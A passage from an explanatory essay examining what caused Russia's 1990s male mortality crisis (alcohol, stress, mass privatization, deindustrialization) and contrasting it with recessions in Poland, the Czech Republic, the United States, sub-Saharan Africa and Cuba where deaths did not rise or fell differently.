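Autopsies can show whether the people who died had been drinking, which regional averages can't. David Zaridze and colleagues examined nearly 25,000 autopsies in Siberia from 1990 to 2004. Among men whose deaths officials had attributed to heart or circulatory disease, 21 percent had lethal or near-lethal levels of alcohol in their blood. Some of the recorded rise in heart disease deaths may therefore have been alcohol poisoning, which would help explain why deaths attributed to a slow disease rose so suddenly.

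The same researchers then studied 48,000 deaths in three Siberian cities. Brainerd reports that they concluded alcohol may have caused more than half of adult men's deaths and a third of women's in Russia between 1990 and 2001.

David Leon and colleagues studied premature deaths among men in Izhevsk, a city near the Urals. They drew attention to the drinking of samogon and of surrogates such as aftershave and antifreeze, which are more dangerous than vodka and cheaper for the same amount of alcohol. These studies make it very hard to deny that drinking killed enormous numbers of Russians. They are less useful for explaining why deaths rose after 1990, because heavy drinking was already common before then and the Izhevsk research dates from the 2000s. Drinking can explain the rise only if it became more common or more dangerous.

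### Popov's objection and the case for stress

Popov (2010), in *Russia's Mortality Crisis*, objects that the rise in deaths supposed to be an after-effect of the anti-alcohol campaign was several times larger than the campaign's own effect. Recorded deaths roughly support him. They fell from about 1.67 million a year before the campaign to about 1.5 million in 1986, then rose to about 2.3 million in 1994. The rise was nearly five times as large as the fall.

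Catch-up deaths can accumulate over several years and then occur close together, which partly answers Popov's objection. But they cannot outnumber the lives saved. If the campaign saved 170,000 people a year for five years, it postponed about 850,000 deaths. Even if all those people had died by the end of 1994, that would be fewer than the 1.15 million deaths above the pre-campaign level. If it saved 400,000 a year, as Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate, it postponed 2 million deaths, which is more than enough. This larger figure depends on their model of how many people would have died without the campaign, because recorded deaths never fell by anywhere near 400,000. Popov's objection therefore makes it unlikely that catch-up deaths explain most of the crisis, though they may explain a good part of it.

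The alcohol explanation does not depend on catch-up deaths, however. Vodka returned to the shops after the campaign, and Brainerd reports that its inflation-adjusted price fell by 77 percent between 1990 and 1994. New drinking could therefore have killed people whom the campaign had never affected.

Popov replies that Russians drank no more in the 1990s than in the early 1980s, while deaths from external causes doubled. This is not decisive, because deaths also depend on how much people drink at a sitting, which estimates of total consumption do not show. Those estimates are also poor, since nobody recorded samogon (home-distilled spirits) or aftershave. Popov's own figures show deaths from alcohol poisoning rising from about 10 per 100,000 people in 1990–91 to nearly 40 in 1994, which suggests that dangerous drinking increased a great deal.

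*The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* (Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues, 2020) used deaths from alcohol poisoning as a measure of harmful drinking in general. These deaths never made up more than 2 percent of the male death rate, so they could not change life expectancy much by themselves. But between 1984 and 2003, yearly changes in the alcohol poisoning death rate and in life expectancy had a correlation of −0.95 for men and −0.94 for women, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Each additional poisoning death per 100,000 men was associated with a fall of about 0.13 years in men's life expectancy.

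Such a close link could also arise if something else drove both drinking and deaths. Popov thinks stress did, and that drinking was mostly a symptom of it. He reports that an index of unemployment, job changes, migration, divorce and inequality predicts fairly well which post-communist countries lost the most life expectancy. It also helps explain why deaths within Russia rose most in the resource-rich north and east, even though output fell less there than elsewhere. Popov argues that these regions' better economic performance came with more migration and inequality. But Azarova and colleagues found that earlier drinking predicted later deaths in the Far East, so the regional evidence does not clearly favour either explanation.

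Stress and alcohol are only partly rival explanations, since a man who loses his job and drinks himself to death fits both. Danilova and colleagues blame the rise in harmful drinking on cheap alcohol combined with lost jobs, unpaid wages and the collapse of public order. None of these studies can show whether people would have drunk so much if vodka had become cheap in a stable economy, which is the disagreement that matters here.

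### Six explanations compared

Brainerd and Cutler tried to measure how much each proposed cause contributed. They compared changes in the death rates of men aged 25 to 64 across up to 23 post-communist countries between 1989 and 2000. They also used a survey that followed about 4,000 Russian households from 1994 to 2002 and recorded the deaths of 432 men.

| Proposed cause | Main evidence | Share of Russia's increase |
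|---|---|---|
| Worse emergency medical care | Patients were no more likely to die after a stroke | Little |
| Smoking, obesity, high blood pressure | Rates changed little | Little |
| Alcohol | Predicted deaths across countries and in the survey | About a quarter |
| Less fruit and fewer vegetables | Consumption fell by less than 4 percent over the whole period | About 3 percent |
| Poverty and hunger | Did not predict which men died | Little |
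| Stress | Deaths rose more where suicide rose or minimum wages fell | About a quarter |

The two estimates for alcohol are close, at 25 percent from the countries and 22 percent from the survey. The estimate for stress is much less secure, because nobody measured stress directly. Brainerd and Cutler used several substitutes, including the minimum wage as a share of the average wage. In Russia this fell from about a third to less than 6 percent, which they take as a sign of how far a person could fall after losing a good job. Alone, it would account for 34 percent of the increase. But a collapsing minimum wage could also indicate that the government had stopped controlling alcohol or policing the streets. People's stated expectations also fit the timing badly, since Russians became slightly more hopeful in the first years of the transition, when deaths were already rising.

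About half of the increase remains unexplained. That figure is uncertain because adding the two quarters together assumes that alcohol and stress acted separately. The calculation also covers 1989 to 2000, so it may miss causes that mattered only in the worst years, possibly including the brief change in diet. Still, it gives reason to doubt any account that attributes nearly all the deaths to a single cause, whether Gorbachev's campaign or the mass privatization that Azarova and colleagues blame.

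### How long recovery took

Male life expectancy recovered to 61.3 years by 1998, then fell again after that year's financial crisis, to 58.5 in 2002. It began a lasting rise around 2004 and, according to Cornia, returned to its 1989 level in 2012. By 2019 it was 68.2 years, higher than at any earlier time in Russia's history.

Russian men's life expectancy rose by about 8.9 years between 2003 and 2017. Danilova and colleagues link about 3.5 of those years to a decline in harmful drinking and the other 5.4 to different causes, probably including better treatment of heart disease and less smoking. *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* reports that alcohol-related deaths had begun to fall before the main new restrictions on alcohol took effect.

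Russia's output recovered roughly five years sooner than men's life expectancy. Popov estimates that output fell by 45 percent between 1989 and 1998, so it had to grow by 82 percent to return to its 1989 level. It grew by about 7 percent a year over the next decade, fast enough to get there by around 2007. People continued to die in unusual numbers during this growth. Cornia counts 3.2 million excess deaths between 1999 and 2005, twice his figure for 1989 to 1994, although some of them reflect an ageing population.

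## Russia: whether the economic transition caused the deaths

Researchers disagree about what caused the drinking and heart disease that killed so many Russian men. Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues describe two camps in *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (2021). One argues that losing jobs, status and security drove people to despair. The other blames cheap alcohol and drinking habits that working-class men had acquired under communism.

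### From the factory to the grave

In January 1992 the Russian government stopped setting most prices, and the inflation that followed wiped out people's savings. The government then began mass privatization, the rapid transfer of a large share of state enterprises to private owners. Many enterprises could no longer sell what they made. Some dismissed workers, while others kept them on but paid them late or not at all.

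Large Soviet factories also provided housing, clinics, canteens, day care and holidays for their employees and their families. According to *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017), enterprises stopped providing these services when they were privatised. Local authorities usually took them over but had too little money to run them well. A worker could therefore lose his clinic and his children's nursery even if he kept his job.

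The last step in the proposed causal chain is that insecurity leads to death. Cornia cites research showing that severe stress affects blood pressure and clotting, and that people under stress drink and smoke more. Studies of factory closures in Western countries had also found that sudden job loss led to heart trouble, mental illness and deaths. This evidence makes the chain plausible, but it doesn't show that the effect was large enough to explain Russia's crisis. Most of the research has focused on privatization because its speed varied between countries and between towns, so researchers can compare places where it was faster with places where it was slower.

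### The cross-country study and its critics

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatizer if it transferred at least 25 percent of its large state enterprises to the private sector within two years, using vouchers and giveaways to company insiders. After adjusting for changes in income, the freeing of prices and trade, and other differences between countries, they found that mass privatization was associated with a 12.8 percent rise in men's death rates, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.9 to 17.7 percent.

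They suggested that mass privatization may have raised deaths through unemployment, since it was also associated with a 56 percent rise in male unemployment. The estimated effect on deaths was smaller where more people belonged to social organizations. Where over 45 percent of the population did, the effect was 3.4 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Earle and Gehlbach (2010) reanalysed the data in *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* and found that the result was fragile. A short version in *The Lancet*, *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?* (2010), covers only the former Soviet Union, because Stuckler and colleagues had found no such link in central and eastern Europe. Earle and Gehlbach recoded the privatization measure because the original coding did not match its published description. They also tried allowing one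 or two years for a policy to affect deaths, and giving each country its own long-term mortality trend. Any one of these changes greatly weakened the link, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and separate trends, privatization even appeared to lower mortality.

The coding problem is the simplest criticism and is hard to answer. The delay is more debatable. Russian death rates peaked in 1994 and then fell for four years. If privatization in 1993 could affect deaths only from 1995, the calculation counts the peak as occurring before the policy took effect, and the policy then appears to lower death rates. A long delay makes sense for a man whose health declines over years of unemployment, but another man may drink himself to death within weeks of losing his job. Separate trends can also hide a real effect, because with only fourteen years of data the trend line may absorb part of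 any rise that privatization caused.

The economist Christopher Gerry and his colleagues raised a more basic problem with timing. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that they dated Russia's mass privatization programme from December 1992 to June 1994, so it could not have affected deaths in 1992 and could have had only a weak effect in 1993. The crisis was well under way by then, and on Cornia's figures, the murder rate among men aged 35 to 39 more than tripled between 1989 and 1993. Freed prices and the collapse of the Soviet state came early enough to have caused these deaths, but mass privatization mostly came too late.

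Stuckler, King and McKee (2010) replied in *The Lancet* that their critics had made biologically implausible assumptions and committed "data torture". They also objected that both critical letters had authors who had received money from organizations that supported privatization. Stuckler told RFE/RL that the original article had claimed only an association. Earle answered that the article had called privatization a "crucial determinant" of the differences in mortality, which is a causal claim. If RFE/RL reported him correctly, Earle was wrong to say that Soviet mortality had begun rising in 1985 and 1986. It was falling then because of the anti-alcohol campaign.

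Gerry (2012), in *The journals are full of great studies*, concluded that privatization's effect on death rates disappears in a model that properly accounts for how death rates change over time. Stuckler and colleagues responded partly by comparing Russia with Belarus, which had no mass privatization. But Cornia reports that male life expectancy in Belarus fell for eleven years in a row from 1989, which weakens their comparison. In *Re-revisiting the mass privatisation – mortality debate*, Gerry accepted that deaths had soared but denied that data on 24 countries could support such a strong claim about the cause. He seems to be right, because the cross-country figures are compatible with either a harmful effect of privatization or no effect.

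### Whether privatization cost jobs

Data from within Russia gave the theory little support at first. Earle and Gehlbach found no evidence that privatization had raised mortality in Russia's regions in the early 1990s. In an article for CEPR, a network of economists, Earle also reported that privatization did not systematically reduce employment. He and his co-authors had studied nearly every manufacturing firm that Hungary, Romania, Russia and Ukraine inherited from communism, comparing privatized firms with state-owned ones in the same industry and year. In Russia, firms sold to domestic owners produced less but kept slightly more workers than they otherwise would have.

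This is strong evidence against the idea that privatization killed mainly through mass layoffs, but it doesn't show that workers were secure. A firm that produces less with the same number of people has less money to pay each of them, and the study did not cover unpaid wages or closed clinics. The study also compares firms with one another, so it cannot detect harm the transition did to all of them.

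### Twenty factory towns

To look more closely at the people who died, Azarova and colleagues compared 20 towns in European Russia in a 2017 study. Each town had 5,000 to 100,000 inhabitants and a main enterprise that employed more than 7.5 percent of the whole population. The next largest enterprise was at most a third of that size. In ten of the towns, the main enterprise had transferred at least 90 percent of its shares to private owners within two consecutive years between 1992 and 1998. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in any such period.

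The researchers paired each fast town with a slow one that was similar on eight characteristics: the death rate, deaths from alcohol poisoning, population, the proportion of dependants, wages, doctors, housing space and air pollution (Irdam, King and colleagues, 2016, *Mortality in Transition*). The wage figures were from 1992 and the rest were from 1991.

Russian death certificates do not record how much a man drank or whether he had lost his job. Interviewers therefore visited every fourth household along their routes between November 2014 and March 2015 and asked people about their parents, their two eldest siblings and, for women, their first husband or long-term partner. They completed 13,932 usable interviews. The main analysis covered 12,086 male relatives who were aged 20 to 69 in 1992 and had lived in the towns for most of the decade. By the end of 1998, 534 of the 5,018 men in the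 fast towns had died (10.6 percent), compared with 656 of the 7,068 in the slow towns (9.3 percent).

| Period and adjustments | Men's extra mortality in fast towns (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998, adjusted for age | 15 | 3 to 29 |
| Also for education and occupation | 17 | 5 to 31 |
| Also for poverty, marriage, drinking and smoking | 13 | 1 to 26 |
| First five years after privatization, adjusted for age, education and occupation | 21 | 8 to 37 |
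| 1999–2006, same adjustments | 18 | 8 to 30 |

The 13 percent figure that people usually quote may underestimate the full effect, because the calculation compares men with similar drinking habits. If privatization killed some men by leading them to drink more, this adjustment removes those deaths. Women's mortality was 18 percent higher in the towns that privatized fast, but far fewer women died, so the uncertainty interval ran from 3 percent lower to 43 percent higher.

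Two checks strengthen the result by suggesting that fast towns were not just unhealthier places to begin with. The two groups of towns had similar mortality between 1985 and 1991, before any privatization. Among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere, mortality did not differ between those from fast towns and those from slow towns.

Even so, the finding depends on very few deaths. If mortality in the fast towns was 13 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, about 61 of the 534 deaths there were extra. The study covered twelve thousand men, but privatization varied only between the twenty towns where they lived. A bad hospital or a local supply of poisonous spirits could affect hundreds of men at once. When the researchers allowed for differences between towns, the interval around their 17 percent estimate widened to between 1 and 36 percent. The same allowance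 would probably push the lower end of the interval around the 13 percent estimate below zero.

Another weakness is the study's reliance on memory, since the interviews took place more than twenty years after some of the deaths. People are more likely to remember roughly when a father or brother died than how often he drank. For survivors, the study recorded drinking at the time of the interview, which may differ from how much they drank in the 1990s. The study also omits families with nobody left to interview and men who moved away. If healthy men left the towns that privatized quickly to find work, those who stayed would have had higher death rates even if privatization harmed no one. But if widows left, the study missed some of their husbands' deaths.

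Vlassov and Vishnevsky (2017), in *Privatisation and mortality in Russia*, raise the possibility that the towns that privatized slowly were privileged. The government at first banned privatizing some enterprises, and the towns around them may have kept receiving supplies from the centre. The researchers answer that enterprises and local or regional authorities chose the speed of privatization for political reasons, not because of economic weakness or social conditions. That addresses the concern that failing factories were privatized first, but it doesn't rule out continued support for the slow towns.

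The study's figures also make unemployment an unlikely explanation. Men who did not work in the 1990s had 40 percent higher mortality than unskilled manual workers, but they made up about 13 percent of the men in both groups of towns. Serious poverty was no more common in the towns that privatized fast. Frequent drinking was slightly more common there, at 15 percent of men compared with 12 percent. If fast privatization did kill people, it was probably through insecurity, lower pay or lost services, none of which the study measured directly.

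### How much a 13 percent difference could explain

In Russia as a whole, the death rate of men aged 20 to 64 rose 68 percent between 1990 and 1994, from 1,113 to 1,875 per 100,000, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* (Grigoriev, Jasilionis and colleagues, 2026).

If every man in Russia had lived in a fast-privatizing town, and fast privatization had raised the death rate by exactly 13 percent, the 1994 rate without it would have been 1,875 / 1.13 ≈ 1,659. Fast privatization would account for 216 of the additional 762 deaths per 100,000, or 28 percent. Without it, the death rate would still have risen by about half.

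This estimate is generous, because many Russians lived in places where the main employer was privatized slowly or where no single employer mattered so much. If half of all men were exposed, the share falls to 15 percent. The uncertainty in the original estimate matters even more. If every man was exposed, its interval of 1 to 26 percent corresponds to 2 to 51 percent of the increase. These shares would be higher if measured against the baseline from before the anti-alcohol campaign.

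Rapid privatization therefore probably explains no more than about a quarter of the increase in mortality, and perhaps very little. This estimate covers only the effect of privatizing quickly, which was one part of the economic transition. Men in towns that privatized slowly also lived through inflation, unpaid wages and the collapse of the Soviet state, and a comparison between towns cannot measure harm that was common to all of them.

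### The loss of industrial jobs

Scheiring and colleagues studied deindustrialization, the loss of industrial jobs, regardless of who owned the factories. Their published paper, *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023), covers 514 towns in European Russia, with 20.9 million inhabitants, from 1991 to 1999, and 52 towns in Hungary from 1989 to 1995. The researchers controlled for lasting differences between towns.

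Researchers found that men's death rates rose more where industrial employment fell more. Hazardous drinking explained some of the link, and it also increased with job losses after they accounted for alcohol availability. This finding fits the proposed causal chain better than the privatization studies do, because workers experienced job losses directly. It also avoids the question of whether private owners dismissed more people than state managers did.

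But a town that loses its factory often loses tax revenue, policing and its healthiest young men at the same time. The researchers tried to control for migration, but it is hard to measure in such a disordered period. The three main studies that attribute the deaths to the transition are also not independent, because King, McKee and Stuckler co-wrote all three.

Hungary lost a larger share of its industrial jobs than Russia, but its male life expectancy fell by only about 1.5 years between 1988 and 1994. Scheiring and colleagues credit Hungary's social and economic policies with offsetting much of the damage. *The Wounds of Post-Socialism*, a study of Hungarian towns, found that severe deindustrialization was associated with higher mortality among men. Women in towns where the state had kept its companies longer had 26 percent lower odds of dying between 1995 and 2004 than women in towns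 dominated by domestic private owners. Workers told interviewers that they saw state involvement as a cushion.

### Why Poland and the Czech Republic escaped

Poland and the Czech Republic also had what economists called shock therapy. *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'* (Fihel and Pechholdová, 2017) describes rapid and radical reforms by both governments, followed by recession, inflation and unemployment. The Czechs also gave away many large enterprises through vouchers. But Czech life expectancy began a lasting rise in 1990 and Polish life expectancy in 1992. By 2013 men in both countries were living about seven years longer than in 1991.

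Poland also had excess deaths, about 30,000 in 1990 and 1991 by Cornia's count, measured against the 1989 level. Scaled to Russia's population, that is roughly 117,000 over two years, while Russia had more than 700,000 in 1994 alone.

The two countries' recessions were shorter and milder, and fewer people lost work. Between 1989 and 1995, total employment fell by 1 percent in the Czech Republic, 12 percent in Poland and 22 percent in Hungary, according to Scheiring and colleagues. Of the three, Hungary had the worst trend in men's life expectancy, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a worse crisis in Hungary than in Russia, so the number of jobs lost cannot be the whole explanation.

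What happened to people after they lost their jobs may matter more. Cornia reports that the central European countries set up extensive labour market programmes for the unemployed and raised public spending on health. Total Czech health spending grew from 3.9 percent of GDP in 1990 to 5.9 percent in 1995. In Russia and several other former Soviet countries, health spending per person fell by 15 to 30 percent early in the transition. Better treatment, healthier diets and less smoking all helped reduce deaths from heart disease in Poland and the Czech Republic. But health care cannot explain why so many Russians died from murder, suicide and poisoning. Russia's police and courts also weakened far more than those of central Europe.

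Rough estimates show alcohol consumption rising by about the same amount in Poland and Russia, from 8 to 11 litres per person in Poland between 1988 and 1991, and from 11.8 to 14.5 litres in Russia between 1989 and 1993. The increase evidently did much less harm in Poland, so the amount people drank cannot by itself explain the difference between the two countries. Poles also moved from spirits to beer during the transition, while many Russians went on drinking large amounts of spirits at a sitting.

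Russia had a deeper collapse, a weaker state and more dangerous drinking than Poland and the Czech Republic, and it did less to protect people. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed. Some of them also predated the reforms. Grigoriev and colleagues show that Russian men already had the highest death rates among twelve countries of the region in the early 1980s. Still, the Polish and Czech experience makes it very unlikely that market reform and a recession alone would cause a crisis like Russia's.

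### Policy or emergent failure

Russia meets the condition that nobody intended the deaths, and few people seem to have expected them. Cornia recalls widespread hopes that the reforms would lengthen lives, and Stuckler told RFE/RL that no one had foreseen so many deaths among men of working age. Existing research on factory closures made some harm foreseeable, but hardly on this scale. Officials had less excuse after 1994, when the death registers clearly showed what was happening. Cornia argues that attributing the crisis to past shocks or irrelevant factors delayed an effective response.

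The test of dispersed decisions is harder to apply to Russia. The crisis began with government policy in the sense that a small number of people in Moscow freed prices, chose mass privatization and failed to replace the services that enterprises had provided. But thousands of managers then decided whose wages to delay and which clinics to close, local authorities influenced how fast each enterprise went private, and millions of people decided how much to drink. No official controlled the combined result. The crisis was therefore less emergent than the Bangladesh famine of 1974, where the panic began among traders and households, but it was more than the direct effect of a government order.

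The least certain figure is the number of deaths that depended on the economic failure. Brainerd and Cutler estimated that stress caused about a quarter of the increase, which would be around 250,000 of the roughly one million deaths above the pre-campaign baseline. The number would be higher if economic distress also caused much of the drinking, and lower if they overestimated the role of stress. The evidence best supports a toll in the hundreds of thousands, but no study has measured it directly.

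## Slumps in which deaths did not rise

Poland and the Czech Republic went through recessions in the early 1990s without a mortality crisis like Russia's. The United States offers stronger evidence that a slump can reduce output without raising deaths, because its death rate fell during both the Great Depression of the 1930s and the Great Recession of 2007–09. In poor countries, however, more infants die when national income drops.

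### The Great Depression

The American economy shrank every year from 1930 to 1933 and lost more than a quarter of its output. Unemployment reached 22.9 percent in 1932. *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) compared economic growth with death rates for each year from 1920 to 1940. Life expectancy rose from 57.1 years in 1929 to 63.3 in 1933. Nonwhite Americans gained the most, with men's life expectancy rising from 45.7 to 53.8 years and women's from 47.8 to 56.0.

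Of the six major causes of death examined, only suicide became more common. But suicides made up 1.4 percent of deaths in 1930, so even a large increase barely affected the total. Traffic deaths dropped sharply in 1932, the worst year of the slump.

Death rates tended to peak in boom years such as 1923, 1926, 1929 and 1936. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux summarized the pattern in an equation,

Δe = 0.88 − 0.20g

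where g is the year's economic growth in percent and Δe is the change in life expectancy in years. In a year of 5 percent growth, life expectancy falls by 0.12 years. If the economy shrinks by 5 percent, it rises by 1.88 years.

The equation is only a rough guide. Growth accounts for 29 percent of the year-to-year variation. For the four years of the Depression, the equation predicts a gain in life expectancy of nearly 10 years, but the actual gain was 6.2. Measuring from 1929 also makes the gain look larger, because life expectancy had dipped in 1928 and 1929 and some of the later rise was a return to normal. Still, the gain was well above the less than two years that life expectancy would have risen between 1929 and 1933 at its average pace for the whole period.

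The Depression itself may not have caused much of this improvement. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA* (2011) describes a study of 114 cities by David Stuckler and his colleagues. Stuckler had previously blamed mass privatization for deaths in Russia. The study used bank suspensions to measure how badly the Depression had hit each place. Places with more suspensions had more suicides and fewer traffic deaths, but there was no clear link with any other cause of death. Deaths from infectious disease fell regardless of how many banks had suspended business, which suggests that they would have fallen anyway. Either way, a catastrophic loss of output did not cause a general rise in deaths.

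Stuckler and his colleagues think the national ban on alcohol (Prohibition) and President Roosevelt's programme of relief and public works (the New Deal) probably helped prevent a crisis. Fishback, Haines and Kantor (2007), in *Births, Deaths, and New Deal Relief during the Great Depression*, found that relief spending reduced infant deaths and suicides. But the New Deal began only in 1933, so it can't explain why death rates fell in the three years before. Prohibition is a more plausible explanation, and alcohol-related deaths did rise after it ended.

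Some people were still harmed. Researchers at the time reported more malnutrition among poor families, and infant deaths rose in some areas with very high unemployment.

### The Great Recession

National death rates can change for many reasons during a recession, so *Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) divides the United States into 741 areas that roughly correspond to local job markets and compares them. Between 2007 and 2009, unemployment rose by an average of 2.9 percentage points in the least affected quarter of these areas, weighted by population, and by 6.7 points in the worst affected quarter. If recessions raise death rates, the rates should have risen in the worst affected areas relative to the least affected.

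Their model has the same form as the one Bhattacharya and colleagues used for Russia's regions, but it uses the rise in an area's unemployment rate from 2007 to 2009 instead of drinking before the anti-alcohol campaign. It estimates how much age-adjusted death rates differed for each additional percentage point of that rise.

A study of the Great Recession found that each percentage-point rise in an area's unemployment rate lowered its death rate by 0.5 percent in 2007–09. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points on average, which implies a 2.3 percent fall in the death rate. The estimate for 2010–16 is slightly larger but much less certain. The researchers also surveyed more than 300 experts. Half had expected the recession to raise mortality, and 27 percent had expected it to lower mortality.

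Heart and circulatory disease accounted for nearly half of the deaths avoided. About three-quarters of the deaths avoided would have been among people aged 65 or over, most of whom were not working, so it is unlikely that people lived longer mainly because unemployment gave them time to exercise or cook. The researchers think the main cause was a side effect of reduced economic activity, especially cleaner air. Fine particles in the air, which can damage the heart and lungs, declined more in the areas with larger job losses. They estimate that this decline could explain between 20 and 100 percent of the fall in deaths. They found little support for the other explanations they tested, such as fewer infections or better staffing in nursing homes.

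Earlier research found that losing a job raises a person's risk of death. This can be true even if the overall death rate falls during a recession. Suppose that 900 people die in a normal year in a town of 100,000. In a recession, 3,000 people lose their jobs, and about 3 in 1,000 people their age normally die each year. Even if their risk doubles, that adds only 9 deaths. If cleaner air during the recession lowers the whole town's death rate by 3 percent, that prevents 27 deaths, and the town has 18 fewer deaths overall.

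The main weakness of comparing areas is that it would miss any harm the recession did everywhere at once, such as through a stock market crash that frightened the whole country. National death rates fell more slowly after the recession than before, and Finkelstein and colleagues cannot rule out that the recession was partly responsible. They also cite a study by David Cutler and others of almost three dozen countries over 200 years, which found that small recessions were associated with lower mortality and large ones with higher mortality.

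Spain had a much worse slump in those years, but its experience was similar at first. *Business cycle and mortality in Spain* describes research that found that in every group except well-off women, death rates fell faster in 2008–11 than in the four years before the crisis. The decline sped up most among the poorest.

These results strengthen the case that Lucas's calculation suggests. His model assumes a consumer who lives for ever. Finkelstein and colleagues found that including deaths makes recessions in the modern United States look less costly. In one version of their model, it reduced by more than half what a 45-year-old would pay to avoid future recessions.

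### Infant deaths in poor countries

In *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World* (2009), Baird, Friedman and Schady studied 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries. They found that when GDP per head fell by 1 percent, 0.24 to 0.40 more infants died per 1,000 births. In an earlier draft, *Infant mortality over the business cycle in the developing world* (2007), they estimated very roughly that large economic contractions since 1980 might have caused more than a million excess deaths.

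In *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa*, Friedman and Schady (2009) estimated how the global financial crisis would affect infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. They used surveys in which 264,000 women in 30 countries had listed all their children and said when any had died, which gave them about 639,000 births. They removed each country's long-term trends in income and infant mortality, then checked whether more infants died in years when income was below trend.

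A 1 percent fall in GDP per head was associated with 0.34 to 0.48 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, depending on how the researchers modelled the trend. (Their text gives 0.62 as the upper figure, but their results table shows 0.48.) Poorer women might have made up a larger share of mothers in bad years, which would raise infant mortality even if no family was worse off, so they also compared children of the same mother born in better and worse years. The effect was about the same size, though one of the three estimates was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

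To forecast deaths in 2009, they multiplied this effect by the number of births in each country and by the expected fall in its growth rate. For example, if a country had a million births, its growth fell by 3 percentage points, and each point meant 0.4 more infant deaths per 1,000 births, the forecast would be 1,200 extra infant deaths. The total across the countries was between 28,000 and 49,000.

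This is a projection, since nobody counted the deaths. It uses growth forecasts from April 2009 and assumes that the crisis would affect infants as earlier downturns had. With the World Bank's milder estimate of the slowdown, the figure drops to between 16,000 and 23,000. Neither figure includes any deaths among older children or adults. The published version, *How many infants likely died in Africa* (2012), gives 28,000 to 50,000, almost the same range as the original. Earlier, the World Bank's *A sub-prime crisis in the U.S. and infant deaths in Africa* had put the toll at over 700,000, using a quick calculation based on how much infant mortality had typically risen when African growth slowed. Friedman and Schady's method is more careful because it uses individual births and separates the effect of a downturn from longer trends.

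Nearly all the extra deaths were among girls, and the gap widened as the economic shock became larger.

| Fall in GDP per head below trend | Extra deaths per 1,000 boys, for each 1% fall | Extra deaths per 1,000 girls, for each 1% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| More than about 3.4% | 0.14 | 1.73 |
| More than about 5.1% | 0.04 | 2.14 |

None of the figures for boys is statistically distinguishable from zero. Friedman and Schady considered whether hardship causes more miscarriages of weak male fetuses, so that the boys who are born are healthier, but the ratio of boys to girls at birth hardly changed in bad years. They concluded that parents or health workers probably treated girls differently when money was short. In the table, harm also appears to grow faster than the shock. Friedman and Schady projected between 101,000 and 322,000 extra infant deaths if income had fallen 10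 percent below trend across the region.

### Why one recession had opposite effects

About 2.4 million Americans died in 2006. If the estimated 2.3 percent reduction in deaths applied to the whole country, the Great Recession prevented roughly 55,000 American deaths a year. The same financial crisis may have caused nearly as many infant deaths in Africa in 2009.

A recession can save lives by reducing pollution, traffic and other dangers of economic activity, but it can also cause deaths because families and governments have less to spend on food and medical care. Which effect is larger depends on how people live and what they usually die of.

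In the United States most deaths are among the old, many of them from heart disease, which air pollution makes worse. Pensions and public health insurance continue during a recession, so an old person can benefit from cleaner air without losing much income. In the African countries Friedman and Schady studied, about 107 of every 1,000 infants died by about their first birthday even in ordinary times. A poor family that loses income has few savings and often cannot borrow, so it may have to put off taking a sick baby to a clinic or buy less food for a nursing mother.

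Public spending can affect how many people die in a slump. Friedman and Schady report that Peru's public health spending fell by more than half during its crisis of the late 1980s, and that people used essential health services less. In Indonesia's crisis of 1997–98, public spending fell much less and foreign donors made up the difference. Infant mortality seems to have risen far more sharply in Peru. Two countries are not enough to establish the cause, but the comparison fits the idea that a recession is more dangerous when people lose medical care as well as income.

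### Cuba without Soviet trade

Cuba did most of its trade with the Soviet bloc until the bloc collapsed. Between 1989 and 1993 Cuba's imports fell by about three-quarters and its output by about a third, more than in the American Depression. Fuel ran short, and many people had to walk or cycle to work. But the government kept the ration book, which had entitled every household since 1962 to buy fixed amounts of basic foods cheaply. It also kept clinics open and gave young children priority for scarce milk.

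Manuel Franco and colleagues, in a 2007 article in the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, estimated that the food available in Cuba fell by 36 percent, from 2,899 calories per person a day to 1,863. Sen calculated a 5 percent shortfall in rice for Bengal in 1943. The comparison is not quite fair, since Cubans started with plenty and Bengalis with barely enough. But Cubans had a legal claim to a share of the food, while Bengal's labourers had to compete for rice at the market price.

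Cubans lost weight and became more active, and obesity fell from 14 to 7 percent. Between 1997 and 2002, deaths from diabetes fell by 51 percent, from coronary heart disease by 35 percent and from all causes by 18 percent. Franco and colleagues plausibly attribute much of this decline to the weight loss. But most of the decline came after the economy had begun to recover, so it doesn't show that Cubans were healthier during the worst years.

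During the crisis, the death rate among old people rose modestly. Richard Garfield and Sarah Santana reported in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 1997 that the crisis had mainly harmed adult men and the elderly, while death rates among women and children stayed low. This is roughly what one would expect from a government that put mothers and children first.

Cuba's ration kept people from starving but did not give them an adequate diet. Between 1991 and 1993, more than 50,000 Cubans, about one in 200, developed a nerve disease that blurred their sight or left their limbs numb and painful. Investigators who compared patients with healthy people found that smoking raised the risk and a diet richer in B vitamins lowered it. People who kept chickens or had relatives abroad were also less likely to fall ill. In Sen's terms, they were entitled to food beyond the ration. The government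 gave vitamin tablets to the whole population in 1993, and the epidemic subsided.

### Lower incomes and lost livelihoods

The same fall in average income can have very different effects depending on how the loss is distributed. In two hypothetical villages of 100 households, each household earns 100 coins a month and needs 40 for food. In the first village, every household loses 20 coins of monthly income and can still buy food. In the second, 20 households lose their whole income and the other 80 lose nothing. Average income falls to 80 coins in both villages, but in the second, 20 households cannot buy food.

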